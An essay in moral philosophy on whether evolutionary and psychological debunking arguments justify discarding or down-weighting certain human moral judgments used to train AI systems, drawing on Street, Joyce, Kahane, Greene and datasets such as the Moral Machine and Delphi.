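# Debunking arguments as grounds for discarding moral intuitions from AI training data

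## Moral intuitions, debunking arguments and judgments used as training data

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of how people came to hold it. Nietzsche argued this way against belief in God, and over the past two decades philosophers have used evolutionary biology and psychology to make the same kind of argument against everyday moral judgments. An AI system that answers moral questions learns most of its answers, directly or indirectly, from such judgments, through people's writing, surveys and the verdicts of paid raters. If some class of human judgments comes from a process with no connection to what is right, a developer may have a reason to give that class less influence on training or to leave it out. This possibility went largely unexamined until recently. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) found no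 discussion of evolutionary debunking in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on an appropriate set of values.

### Moral intuitions

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that strikes a person as correct without being inferred from their other beliefs. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) gives the example of torturing a cat, which he immediately judges to be wrong without consulting any other belief. Intuitions can also come slowly, since a person may need to consider a complicated case for a long time before reaching a verdict. A religious education or a long commitment to a moral theory can shape what strikes a person as obvious, and the resulting judgments can still be intuitions.

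Most of the intuitions in dispute are case intuitions, which concern a particular situation rather than a general principle. Whether a judgment is an intuition depends on how the person arrived at it. McMahan points out that "Killing a person is generally wrong" is an intuition for someone who finds it immediately compelling, but not for someone who deduces it from the principle that whatever God prohibits is wrong. Both people would give the same survey answer, so their judgments would have the same label in the resulting dataset.

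Survey answers can also differ from intuitions because people usually report what they believe. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, July 2026) describes a popular view on which an intuition is a way things seem rather than a belief. Someone persuaded by a theory that saving more lives always takes priority may believe it is right to cut up a healthy person for organs that would save five, even though it still seems wrong to them. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer to people who know that the two are equal.

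Many moral philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. Their usual method, reflective equilibrium, is to adjust case judgments and principles to each other until they cohere. Peter Singer rejected this method in 1974. He suspected that intuitive judgments mostly come from discarded religions and obsolete customs, and concluded, in a line McMahan quotes, that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". Following that advice would mean removing every case judgment from the training data. McMahan replies that people accept physics over common sense because of its success in prediction and control, and that no moral theory has a comparable record.

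### Undercutting and the belief pill

In 2006 Richard Joyce, a philosopher who defends a sweeping form of debunking, explained the basic idea with a thought experiment about pills (quoted in Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*). Suppose that one pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and another makes them believe that he won. A man who has believed for years that Napoleon lost then discovers that someone once slipped him the first pill. Although he has learned nothing new about the battle, Joyce thinks he should move the belief to "the dubious list", and presumably keep it there until he finds independent evidence. Napoleon did lose, so the discovery removes the man's grounds for a true belief.

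Epistemologists call this undercutting, which means removing the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. A reliable eyewitness report of a French victory would instead count directly against the belief.

The analogy is imperfect because the pill implants a specific belief, while evolution may have supplied only the capacity for moral judgment, with experience filling in the content. Joyce therefore modified the pill so that it makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon, while triggers in the environment determine at random which beliefs these are. He holds that learning one has taken this pill undermines the beliefs as well. Whether it does depends largely on the triggers, since the pill would seem harmless if they were history books.

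### The common form of a debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces such arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process is off-track.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

A process is off-track if it would produce the same belief whether or not that belief was true. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who finds whatever her son does admirable, and would have found the opposite just as admirable.

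Every belief has some off-track influence in its history, so pointing to one is not enough to establish the causal premise. Had Einstein been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but that doesn't count against his belief. For the premise to hold, the off-track process must leave no room for a truth-tracking one. It must also explain why the person still holds the belief, because someone can adopt a view for a bad reason and later look for good reasons and find them.

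Sinclair shows that a judgment isn't necessarily off-track just because we can explain it without mentioning its truth, so such an explanation doesn't establish the epistemic premise. Suppose I judge that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because evolution gave humans a moral capacity and partly because the act causes unwanted agony. That explanation doesn't mention wrongness. But if causing unwanted agony is what makes the act wrong, my judgment still varies with the truth: had the act not been wrong, it would not have caused the agony, and I would not have condemned it. Sinclair concedes that this reply takes a moral claim about agony for granted, but thinks this is allowed because the burden of proof lies with the debunker. I think this is the crux for training data too, since an argument for removing a class of judgments needs more than a plausible history of how they arose. It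 must also show that the features people were responding to are not the ones that matter.

A debunking argument can show only that a belief is unjustified. Kahane stresses that this does not justify believing the opposite, and that both sides of a dispute may turn out to have debunking explanations. Other reasons may still support the same claim, but in ethics, chains of reasons often end in an intuition. Appealing to a general principle does not help if people accepted the principle only because it fitted the intuition now under suspicion.

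### Selective and global debunking

A debunking argument is selective if it targets only some moral judgments and global if it targets all of them. Joyce's is global. Dale and Saad list selective arguments against egoistic values, beliefs about retribution, favouring one's own species and judgments that rest on duties.

Only selective debunking arguments give a developer grounds for treating some moral examples differently from others. If every moral judgment loses the same amount of support, cutting the weight of every moral example by the same factor leaves their relative influence unchanged. Dale and Saad see a deeper problem with global debunking arguments, which is that if no human value is justified, it becomes unclear what anyone should align an AI system with. Kahane doubts that debunkers can keep their arguments selective, because evolution seems to have shaped so much of moral belief.

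### Two theories and two trolley cases

The best-known selective debunking arguments come from a dispute between two families of moral theory, utilitarianism and deontology. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, counting everyone's happiness and suffering equally. Deontology is the view that duties and rights matter in themselves and can forbid the act with the best outcome. Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house but could do slightly more good overall by spending the day elsewhere. Utilitarianism implies that they should break the promise. The twentieth-century deontologist W. D. Ross thought that the duty to keep it could outweigh the extra good.

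Two imaginary cases dominate the psychological research. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge beside a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path, which will kill him. Bedke reports that people tend to favour pulling the lever and to reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

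Approving of the push is called a characteristically utilitarian judgment, and rejecting it a characteristically deontological one. Each label refers to the theory that would most easily justify the judgment, which the person making it may not hold. The labels also don't divide philosophers neatly. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that some deontologists object even to diverting the trolley.

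### The judgments that AI systems learn from

The largest collection of trolley-like judgments is the Moral Machine, a study in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It produced over 40 million data points. Savulescu and colleagues list the nine preferences that emerged, from strongest to weakest:

1. humans over animals
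2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. the law-abiding over law-breakers
5. people of high social status over people of low status
6. people of healthy weight over the overweight
7. females over males
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

The strength of these preferences varied by region. Respondents in a broadly Western cluster of countries cared more than others about saving the greater number. The preference for saving the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster and stronger in a Southern one.

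Programmers could use such data fairly directly in a driverless car. They have to assign values to the kinds of things it may hit, and could fit those values to the survey responses or train a model to predict whom respondents would spare. Awad and colleagues proposed only that the three strongest preferences serve as building blocks for discussing machine ethics. Savulescu and colleagues object to selecting preferences by strength, because many people would probably favour their own ethnic group if surveyed, and that preference should not influence policy however strong it is.

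Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations. They used it to train Delphi, a research system built on an existing language model, to predict people's judgments from short descriptions. Delphi can learn fairly fine distinctions this way. It judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. On examples it had not seen, it matched the human label 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of that period. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive model, and its score measures agreement with people's judgments, which could be wrong.

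Current language models take in moral judgments less visibly. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), models absorb them from the mass of human writing, and developers also shape models deliberately through written principles, or "constitutions", and through human feedback. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model to predict the next piece of text, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version of the second stage, raters compare two replies to the same request, developers fit a reward model that predicts which reply the raters prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward replies that the reward model scores highly.

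A rater who prefers one reply may be reacting to its accuracy, its tone or its moral stance, and the recorded choice does not show which. Picking out a class of moral judgments is therefore much harder in these data than in the Moral Machine, where each answer concerns one dilemma. It is harder still in the text used for the first stage of training, where moral attitudes appear throughout, including in novels and court reports.

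### Options for a developer who accepts a debunking argument

For labelled data like Delphi's, one can write training as the search for a model f that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a case and yᵢ is a person's label for it, say 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The model's output f(xᵢ) is a probability of "wrong", the loss penalizes the model for missing the label, and the weight wᵢ is normally 1. In an invented dataset, 100 people judge Footbridge and 90 call the push wrong. With a standard loss, a model that could fit this case independently of the others would output 90%. Now suppose the developer accepts an argument that an off-track process produced the 90 verdicts.

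The developer could discard examples by setting their weight to zero. If all 100 answers are removed, the model has to extrapolate from other cases. Removing only the 90 answers against the push leaves ten that all approve of it, so the model learns the opposite verdict, which the debunking argument does not support.

Down-weighting verdicts is milder than discarding them. If each of the 90 verdicts counts for a quarter, the model's target falls from 90% to about 69%. But if all 100 answers count for a quarter, the target stays at 90% and the case has less influence on the model as a whole. Kahane gives a reason to reduce weight by degrees. Where evolution has influenced some beliefs more than others, and people can roughly gauge how much, he suggests "a proportional lowering of justification" instead of wholesale scepticism. Dale and Saad also mention that debunking might change the relative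 weights of values.

Reversing the label, so that "wrong" becomes "not wrong", is the least justified option. An off-track process, like a coin toss, gives no information about the truth, and reversing its output gives none either. Reversal would need evidence that the process is wrong more often than it is right, and a debunking argument alone does not provide that.

Developers could also keep the case and mark it as uncertain, for instance by giving it a target of 50% or by training the model to treat the question as open. This is close to what Dale and Saad think successful debunking achieves, which is lower confidence in a view without certainty that it is mistaken. But a target of 50% pulls the model toward even odds even when other judgments that haven't been debunked would give it good reason to lean one way. If the case is discarded, those judgments can still determine the model's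 answer.

Finally, the developer could collect the judgment again under conditions that weaken the suspected process, for example by giving people more time or describing the same case in several ways. This costs more than editing weights, but it is the only one of these options that adds new evidence about the case. If the 90 verdicts fall to 50 when the wording changes, the developer has learned that some of them depended on the wording, which no account of their evolutionary origin could have shown.

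## The evolutionary argument against moral intuitions

The broadest debunking arguments start from natural selection and apply to every moral judgment in a dataset. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce independently developed the two best-known versions. Both hold that making moral judgments helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have done so whether or not the judgments were true. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified. Street thinks that conclusion is so implausible that we should instead give up the view that moral truths are independent of our attitudes.

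### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value, which she defines as the view that at least some truths about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and considered judgments. If realism is true, cruelty could be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful reflection.

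Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People across times and cultures tend to judge that they have a reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. The opposite judgments are logically possible, but creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to treat being groomed or fed by another chimpanzee as a reason to help it in return.

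She thinks this influence is indirect. People who disagree about whether people ought to help those who help them probably differ in upbringing or culture rather than in their genes. On her account, evolution shaped more basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. People can notice such a tendency in themselves and reject it. But if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have been different too. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, for example, males would often feel a strong pull toward killing offspring that were not their own, and human moral codes would presumably reflect that.

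The realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent moral truths. If they are unrelated, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that ours are probably mostly mistaken.

Sharon Street's "tracking account" is the hypothesis that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, much as it favoured those who could spot predators. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with a simpler one, the "adaptive link" account. On this second account, a moral judgment was useful because it connected a situation to a helpful response, as a reflex connects touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and more of their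 children survived. This explanation does not assume that the judgment was true.

The adaptive link account also explains judgments that many people now reject. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This would have directed help toward relatives and people likely to return it, so it is easy to see why the tendency spread. Defenders of the tracking account can't say that it spread because outsiders matter less unless they accept that outsiders do matter less.

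Street concludes that realists have no good answer on either side of the dilemma. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) disagrees and argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed.

### Joyce's argument

Joyce presented his argument in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) and developed it in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). A set of lecture notes, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), divides his evolutionary story into two stages. Humans first evolved to help their kin. Biologists describe when selection favours such help with Hamilton's rule:

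rB > C

Here B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so selection favours helping a sibling only when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Later, humans evolved to help unrelated people who were likely to help them in return, and to resent those who took help and gave none back.

Joyce thinks a desire to help others is too unreliable to produce this behaviour on its own, since tiredness, distraction or a stronger desire can override it. Someone who believes they are required to help, whatever they want, will help more consistently. He therefore proposes that selection gave humans a disposition to believe in moral obligations, which develops in response to cues from the environment.

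The usefulness of moral beliefs doesn't show that they evolved regardless of their truth. Mathematical beliefs are useful too, and an ancestor who miscounted the predators nearby was in danger because the count was wrong. Joyce therefore needs a further premise, which is step 2 in the lecture notes' reconstruction:

1. We evolved to make moral judgments because making them improved our ancestors' reproductive fitness.
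2. Making these judgments would have improved their fitness even if the judgments were not true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they were not true.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So our moral judgments are unjustified.

Joyce defends the move from 4 to 5 with the case of John, who is paranoid and believes that Sally is out to get him. He would believe this whatever she did, so the fact that he believes it is no reason to think it is true.

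Joyce also argues that moral judgments are probably false. To show this, he needs independent grounds for doubting that there are any moral demands on us, just as we would need independent evidence about Sally to conclude that John is probably wrong. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* points out that if Joyce had such grounds, they would support his conclusion without appealing to evolution.

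### Evidence that selection shaped a particular judgment

Street makes a claim about broad patterns in what people value. A developer who wants to down-weight one class of labels needs evidence that natural selection shaped those particular judgments, because the same survey answer could come from an evolved tendency, a local custom or an argument the respondent has thought through.

A moral intuition can have several causes at once. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, stresses the distinction biologists draw between proximate causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime, and ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary history. A woman might condemn her neighbour for abandoning his children both because she saw them go hungry and because humans evolved to care about the young. Finding the evolutionary cause doesn't rule out the proximate one, so it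 doesn't establish the debunking argument's causal premise.

Some observations would make selection a more likely source than culture. If infants show a tendency before anyone could have taught it, or if closely related species share it, culture probably isn't the whole explanation. Finding the same judgment in many societies is weaker evidence, because societies with the same practical problems may invent the same norm. The most useful evidence would be a detailed pattern that evolutionary theory predicts and the alternatives don't, such as a sense of obligation that follows genetic relatedness even where custom assigns family duties differently.

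If a moral judgment comes mainly from culture, neighbouring societies should often differ on it, and the children of migrants should tend to adopt the judgment of their new home. If reasoning sustains a judgment, people should become less confident in it when they learn that the argument for it fails. Few moral datasets contain the information needed to test these predictions. The regional differences in how strongly Moral Machine participants preferred to spare the young could reflect either an evolved tendency that culture strengthens or weakens, or separate local customs about age.

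The evolutionary claims are contested. Street calls her own account speculative and makes her argument conditional on its being right in outline. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the plausibility of her hypotheses and Joyce's. Hopster (2018) argues in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that such details matter, because the leading arguments depend on substantive claims about how moral judgments evolved.

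Kahane thinks debunkers need only claim that innate dispositions push people toward certain beliefs, without explaining why those dispositions were useful. A disposition that spread by genetic drift (random change in how common a trait is) would have an even weaker connection to moral truth than one that selection had favoured.

Mogensen thinks that arguments based on selection's indifference to moral truth fail, but that we should worry if our morality reflects accidents of ancestry. For example, a whale's tail is horizontal because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, and a vertical tail would have served them just as well. It is hard to test whether a particular moral judgment is this kind of accident, since as far as anyone knows there is no second lineage with moral codes to compare with ours.

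A judgment that came from culture isn't necessarily safe from debunking either. McKay (2023) argues in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* that selection also acts on ideas. A belief that contraception is immoral may spread because the people who hold it have more children, and a belief in a duty to impose one's way of life on others may spread because its holders conquer or absorb their neighbours. McKay suggests that even belief in equal access to education may have survived because of its economic advantages. This makes the debunking argument depend less on biology, but also extends it to judgments that many debunkers want to keep.

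### Whether useful moral judgments would also be true

Critics reply to step 2 of Joyce's argument that some third factor could explain both why a judgment was useful and why it is true. As *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* describes the reply, the same features that make moral behaviour good for reproductive fitness also make it morally required.

David Enoch gave a well-known reply to this argument in 2010. He assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors toward judgments that promoted survival, so if survival is good, many of those judgments will be true, even if our ancestors couldn't perceive moral facts. For example, selection favoured parents who thought they should feed their hungry children, because feeding children keeps them alive. On Enoch's assumption, keeping them alive is also good, so it is no coincidence that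 the parents' judgment is true.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a similar approach, starting from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if this claim is true and the other side if it is false. Either way, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

An obvious objection to these replies is that they assume a moral claim when the reliability of all moral claims is in question. A thought experiment in Koon's *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (2021) helps show why this might matter. Human explorers meet aliens called the Transarcturians, who refuse to enter certain forests because they are "forbidden". They can't give any further reason, though their philosophers argue about whether to minimize the total time anyone spends there or to treat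 staying out as a duty. The explorers find lead under the forests and infer that radioactive thorium once lay there and caused mutations in reproductive cells. Selection then favoured individuals who felt obliged to keep out. Koon thinks that when the Transarcturians learn this, they lose their justification for believing that the forests are forbidden.

A Transarcturian could respond in Enoch's style by assuming that it is wrong to enter places where thorium once lay. Transarcturians' intuitions would then be reliable, because selection made them avoid exactly those places. This is unconvincing because nothing supports the assumption except the intuitions under suspicion. Koon's formal version of the debunking argument also requires independent support. We would need to check our moral sense using another way of forming beliefs that is not open to similar doubts, and Koon thinks we have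 none.

But the story seems more persuasive as a case of selective debunking. The Transarcturians' belief about the forests is isolated from the rest of their ethics, so they can give it up and use their other values to decide what to do next. A human who gave up the belief that pain is bad would also lose the reason for many other judgments. To accept a global debunking argument, we would have to suspend all these judgments at once.

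A developer who accepts a third-factor reply can use it to sort labels. The assumption that suffering is bad gives some support to judgments that condemn causing it, but none to hostility toward harmless outsiders. This sorting depends on that moral assumption. Both kinds of judgment may have been adaptive, so their evolutionary history doesn't indicate which to keep.

### Whether reflection can correct evolved intuitions

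People may be able to reason their way past the moral tendencies evolution gave them. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whose work McKay discusses at length, thinks that people can train themselves to recognize the features that make actions right or wrong. His example is condemning the Taliban's treatment of girls because it is unjust, cruel and demeaning. If people have correctly recognized that these features make the treatment wrong, then moral facts help to explain their judgment. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* draws a parallel with mathematics. An account of competent mathematical beliefs that mentioned only biological and social causes would leave out that people had recognized good reasons for them.

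Street anticipated this reply. She agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but thinks reflection always involves testing some evaluative judgments against others. If selection distorted all the judgments we started with, we are testing distorted judgments against other distorted judgments.

McKay illustrates the point with a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. However carefully the scientist thinks about the data, he won't reach the right conclusions from them alone. He might correct them using other knowledge, but moral reflection has no independent source of correction, because it has to start from some prior sense of what counts as a moral reason. FitzPatrick objects that this begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly bad. McKay replies that he assumes only that our starting points are probably misleading, and argues from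 this that the beliefs we reach by reflecting on them are probably unreliable too.

One response to the argument would be to find moral beliefs that selection didn't shape. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau suggests looking for ones with no clear survival advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay thinks escaping selection would count against a belief. Our eyesight and basic sense of number are reliable largely because selection removed the versions that got things wrong, so a moral capacity that never went through that process would be accurate only by luck.

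Another suggestion is that some moral claims are true by definition, so that anyone who fully understands "cruelty" and "wrong" can see that cruelty is wrong. McKay compares this to knowing that mermaids have tails, which doesn't show that mermaids exist. If wrongness is part of what "cruelty" means, we still have to find out whether any acts are cruel in that sense.

McKay makes a strong case that reflection cannot be independent of evolved intuitions, but it is less clear that reflection cannot improve them. A scientist with bad data can often find mistakes by checking the measurements against each other if the errors are unrelated, but this won't reveal an error that all the measurements share. A moral learner faces the same limit, because averaging over more raters removes individual mistakes and moods but not any evolved bias they all share.

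### Kahane's two objections to selective debunking

Kahane raises two objections to the selective use of evolutionary arguments.

First, the debunking argument presupposes objectivism, the view that there are evaluative truths independent of our attitudes. A process can be off-track only if there is a truth for it to track. If our deepest concerns are the source of value, it makes little sense to object that natural selection produced them without regard to the truth about value. Kahane notes the odd consequence that becoming an objectivist could by itself force someone to change their mind about a practical moral question. An opponent who rejects objectivism, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did, can ignore the debunking argument.

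Kahane's other objection is that the argument extends beyond the intuitions it targets. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, asks whether we can comfortably ignore distant children in need if we do so only because our ancestors never encountered faraway people. Kahane answers that evolution also explains why we care about nearby children, so the same discomfort could lead someone to help nobody. A consistent egoist could ask why they should sacrifice anything for others merely because evolution made humans responsive to others' needs.

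The evolutionary argument also applies to egoism, because animals that care about their own survival tend to leave more offspring. It applies as well to the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which Kahane regards as some of the most obvious targets.

Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think that universal benevolence escapes the evolutionary argument, since caring equally about everyone seems to bring no evolutionary advantage. Kahane had already objected to Singer's version of this idea. He imagines a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting the first patch was pointless, counting more grass doesn't give the project a point. In the same way, if evolution debunks our concern for the people close to us, we can't restore its justification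 by extending it to everyone.

A stable middle position might still be possible, in which evolutionary arguments debunk some values but not others. Kahane allows for this but expects that they would debunk very many. He also doubts that the remaining values would resemble any familiar moral theory, since philosophers developed all of those theories by reflecting on judgments that evolution had influenced. Arguments against narrower classes of judgments, such as those about retribution or favouring one's own species, have to show why the process behind those judgments is worse than the process behind the rest.

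### Lower confidence in every label

A simple model shows what a global debunking argument would do to a dataset. Suppose that each human judgment about a case is correct with probability r, that people's errors are independent, and that "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally likely to be the true answer before anyone is asked. Three people judge an act wrong and one judges it not wrong. The odds that it is wrong are then

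(r / (1 − r))³⁻¹ = (r / (1 − r))²

If r is 0.8, the odds that "wrong" is the correct answer are 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Suppose a debunking argument persuades the developer to lower r to 0.6 for everyone. The probability falls to about 69%, so "wrong" is still the better supported answer. At 0.5 the judgments carry no information, and the developer has no reason to prefer either answer. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore weakens the support for "wrong" but never makes the one dissenter more likely to be right than the other three.

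Selective debunking can change a moral conclusion. Suppose two judgments from class A say that an act is wrong and one from class B says that it isn't. If all three are 80% reliable, the probability that the act is wrong is 80%. If the developer lowers only the reliability of class A, to 60%, that probability falls to 36%. But the developer needs a reason to think that class A is less reliable than class B, and a global argument does not provide one.

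The assumption that errors are independent may be false, because evolution may have given everyone the same bias. Most people would rather have had a severe pain in the past than have a milder one in the future. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Derek Parfit argues that if evolution explains this preference, we would all have it whether or not it was justified, so the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is justified. A developer might therefore put less trust in high agreement among raters, which many data-cleaning methods treat as a sign of quality. This reasoning too would apply to every class of judgment with an evolutionary explanation, including the judgment that suffering is bad.

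Debunking arguments matter when a developer wants to use people's judgments as evidence of how an AI system should act, but they don't affect a purely descriptive system like Delphi.

### Serving the values that evolution produced

Some people who work on AI alignment use the evolutionary explanation for the opposite purpose. They want AI systems to serve people, which they think requires no theory of moral truth. On their view, human values are the preferences that evolution gave people, from a liking for parks and mild weather to a sense of fairness. Evolutionary psychology would define what an AI system should learn, and the system could help fill in the details. An evolutionary explanation of a judgment would then be a reason to keep it in the training data, whether or not the judgment is correct.

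The view allows for mistakes. Evolution adapted people to life as hunter-gatherers, and some of the resulting tendencies, such as a strong taste for sugar, now harm them. People often want help resisting these tendencies, and the ability to reconsider one's values may itself have evolved. An AI system built on this view would therefore not encourage every impulse.

Evolved preferences leave many questions open, such as how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, and evolutionary psychology is still far from a detailed account of these preferences. They also conflict, since the tendency to treat outsiders worse seems to be as much a product of evolution as the sense of fairness. A defender could say that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, everyone does better by treating the whole species as one group. That may well be true, but this argument favors one evolved tendency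 over another, and it relies on a view about which results are better.

A realist would reply that explaining why people value something doesn't settle whether it is valuable. An AI system that served the evolved values of the Transarcturians would help them guard empty forests forever. If there are moral truths, a system could likewise serve human values perfectly and still help people do serious wrong. But Street's dilemma also applies to whatever values the realist proposes instead, so the realist needs to answer it before claiming to offer the AI system a better target.

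A constructivist would agree that evolved values don't have to match an independent truth. In the version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, they would judge that they do. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons, because their present judgments may not survive reflection. An evolved tendency has no special authority on this view, but its origin doesn't automatically count against it. A judgment's standing depends on whether people would still endorse it after thinking it through with the relevant facts, including its origin.

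A developer could therefore ask raters to judge a set of cases, read the best available explanation of why humans tend to judge them that way, and judge them again. If many raters withdrew their preference for their own ethnic group but kept their preference for their own children, a constructivist would have some reason to treat the two kinds of labels differently. A realist would find this less persuasive, because all the raters could keep their judgments after reading the explanation and still be mistaken.

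## The argument that some intuitions are unreliable heuristics

An evolutionary explanation fits so many moral judgments that it rarely gives a developer a reason to trust some of them more than others. Psychologists have offered a narrower argument that some judgments come from mental shortcuts that work well in everyday life but fail in unusual cases. A developer who could identify those judgments would have a reason to give them less weight, provided that the shortcuts exist and fail in the cases at issue.

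### Greene's dual-process theory

Most people would divert the trolley in Switch but would not push the man in Footbridge. Joshua Greene proposed that this is because the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong automatic emotion, while the thought of pulling a lever does not. Controlled reasoning about costs and benefits favours saving the five in both cases, but in Footbridge it has to overcome the emotion and usually fails. Greene's dual-process theory generalizes this explanation, holding that automatic emotional responses tend to produce characteristically deontological judgments and controlled reasoning tends to produce characteristically utilitarian ones.

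In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. A moral dilemma counted as "personal" if the act would seriously injure particular people and did more than deflect an existing threat onto them. Footbridge was personal by this definition, unlike Switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion and less in areas linked to working memory, although one of the working-memory results did not appear in the second experiment. Participants also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one, as they would if approval meant overriding an emotion.

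These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) points out that the scans showed different brain activity for different kinds of dilemma, but did not show that approving and rejecting the same act used different parts of the brain. Many of the areas involved also have several functions, so activity there doesn't reveal which process is at work. The difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the act. When other researchers removed those dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared.

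Greene and another group of colleagues ran a more direct test in 2008, with 82 students. If utilitarian judgments need controlled reasoning, a distracting task should interfere with them. The students read dilemmas like Footbridge while digits scrolled across the screen, and some had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. The theory would also lead one to expect the task to make utilitarian judgments less common, but it didn't.

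Some of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is needed for normal social emotions. The patients had roughly normal intelligence but little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. They judged 50 scenarios, as did 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

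The groups gave similar answers to the impersonal dilemmas but differed on 13 personal dilemmas that divided opinion within the comparison groups, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. On these, the patients' odds of approving the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise 50% approval to about 82%. The patients had not become indifferent to harm, since all six, like nearly everyone else, condemned abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

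Six patients is a small sample, but *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two other lesion studies with the same result. What the damage removed is less clear. A review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that such patients also neglect intentions and judge attempted and accidental harms mostly by their results, which few people would consider an improvement. The patients' judgments therefore suggest that emotion contributes to the verdict on Footbridge, but not that people judge better without that emotion.

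### Later tests of fast and slow judgment

If the theory is right that utilitarian judgments correct an earlier emotional response, people who end up with a utilitarian answer should often start with a deontological one. Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested this by asking people for the first answer that came to mind and then letting them reconsider. According to Quinlan and Cohen, people gave utilitarian answers both times in about 74% of cases and moved from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one in only about 11%. So most people who finally gave the utilitarian answer (87.5%) had also given it first.

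About 85% of the final answers were utilitarian, far more than one would expect in Footbridge, so the result may be weaker evidence about dilemmas in which most people reject the utilitarian option. But it shows that a quick answer can be utilitarian. As *Dual processes and moral conflict* argues, people who give the deontological answer also seem to notice the utilitarian case without much thought.

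Other experiments try to change how much people deliberate. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 of them, with 14,003 participants. These experiments gave people a distracting task, tired them out beforehand, set a deadline, or asked them to think carefully. On average, the conditions that favoured deliberation raised utilitarian judgment by 0.06 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. If half the participants would otherwise have approved of the sacrifice, an effect of that size would raise approval to about 52%.

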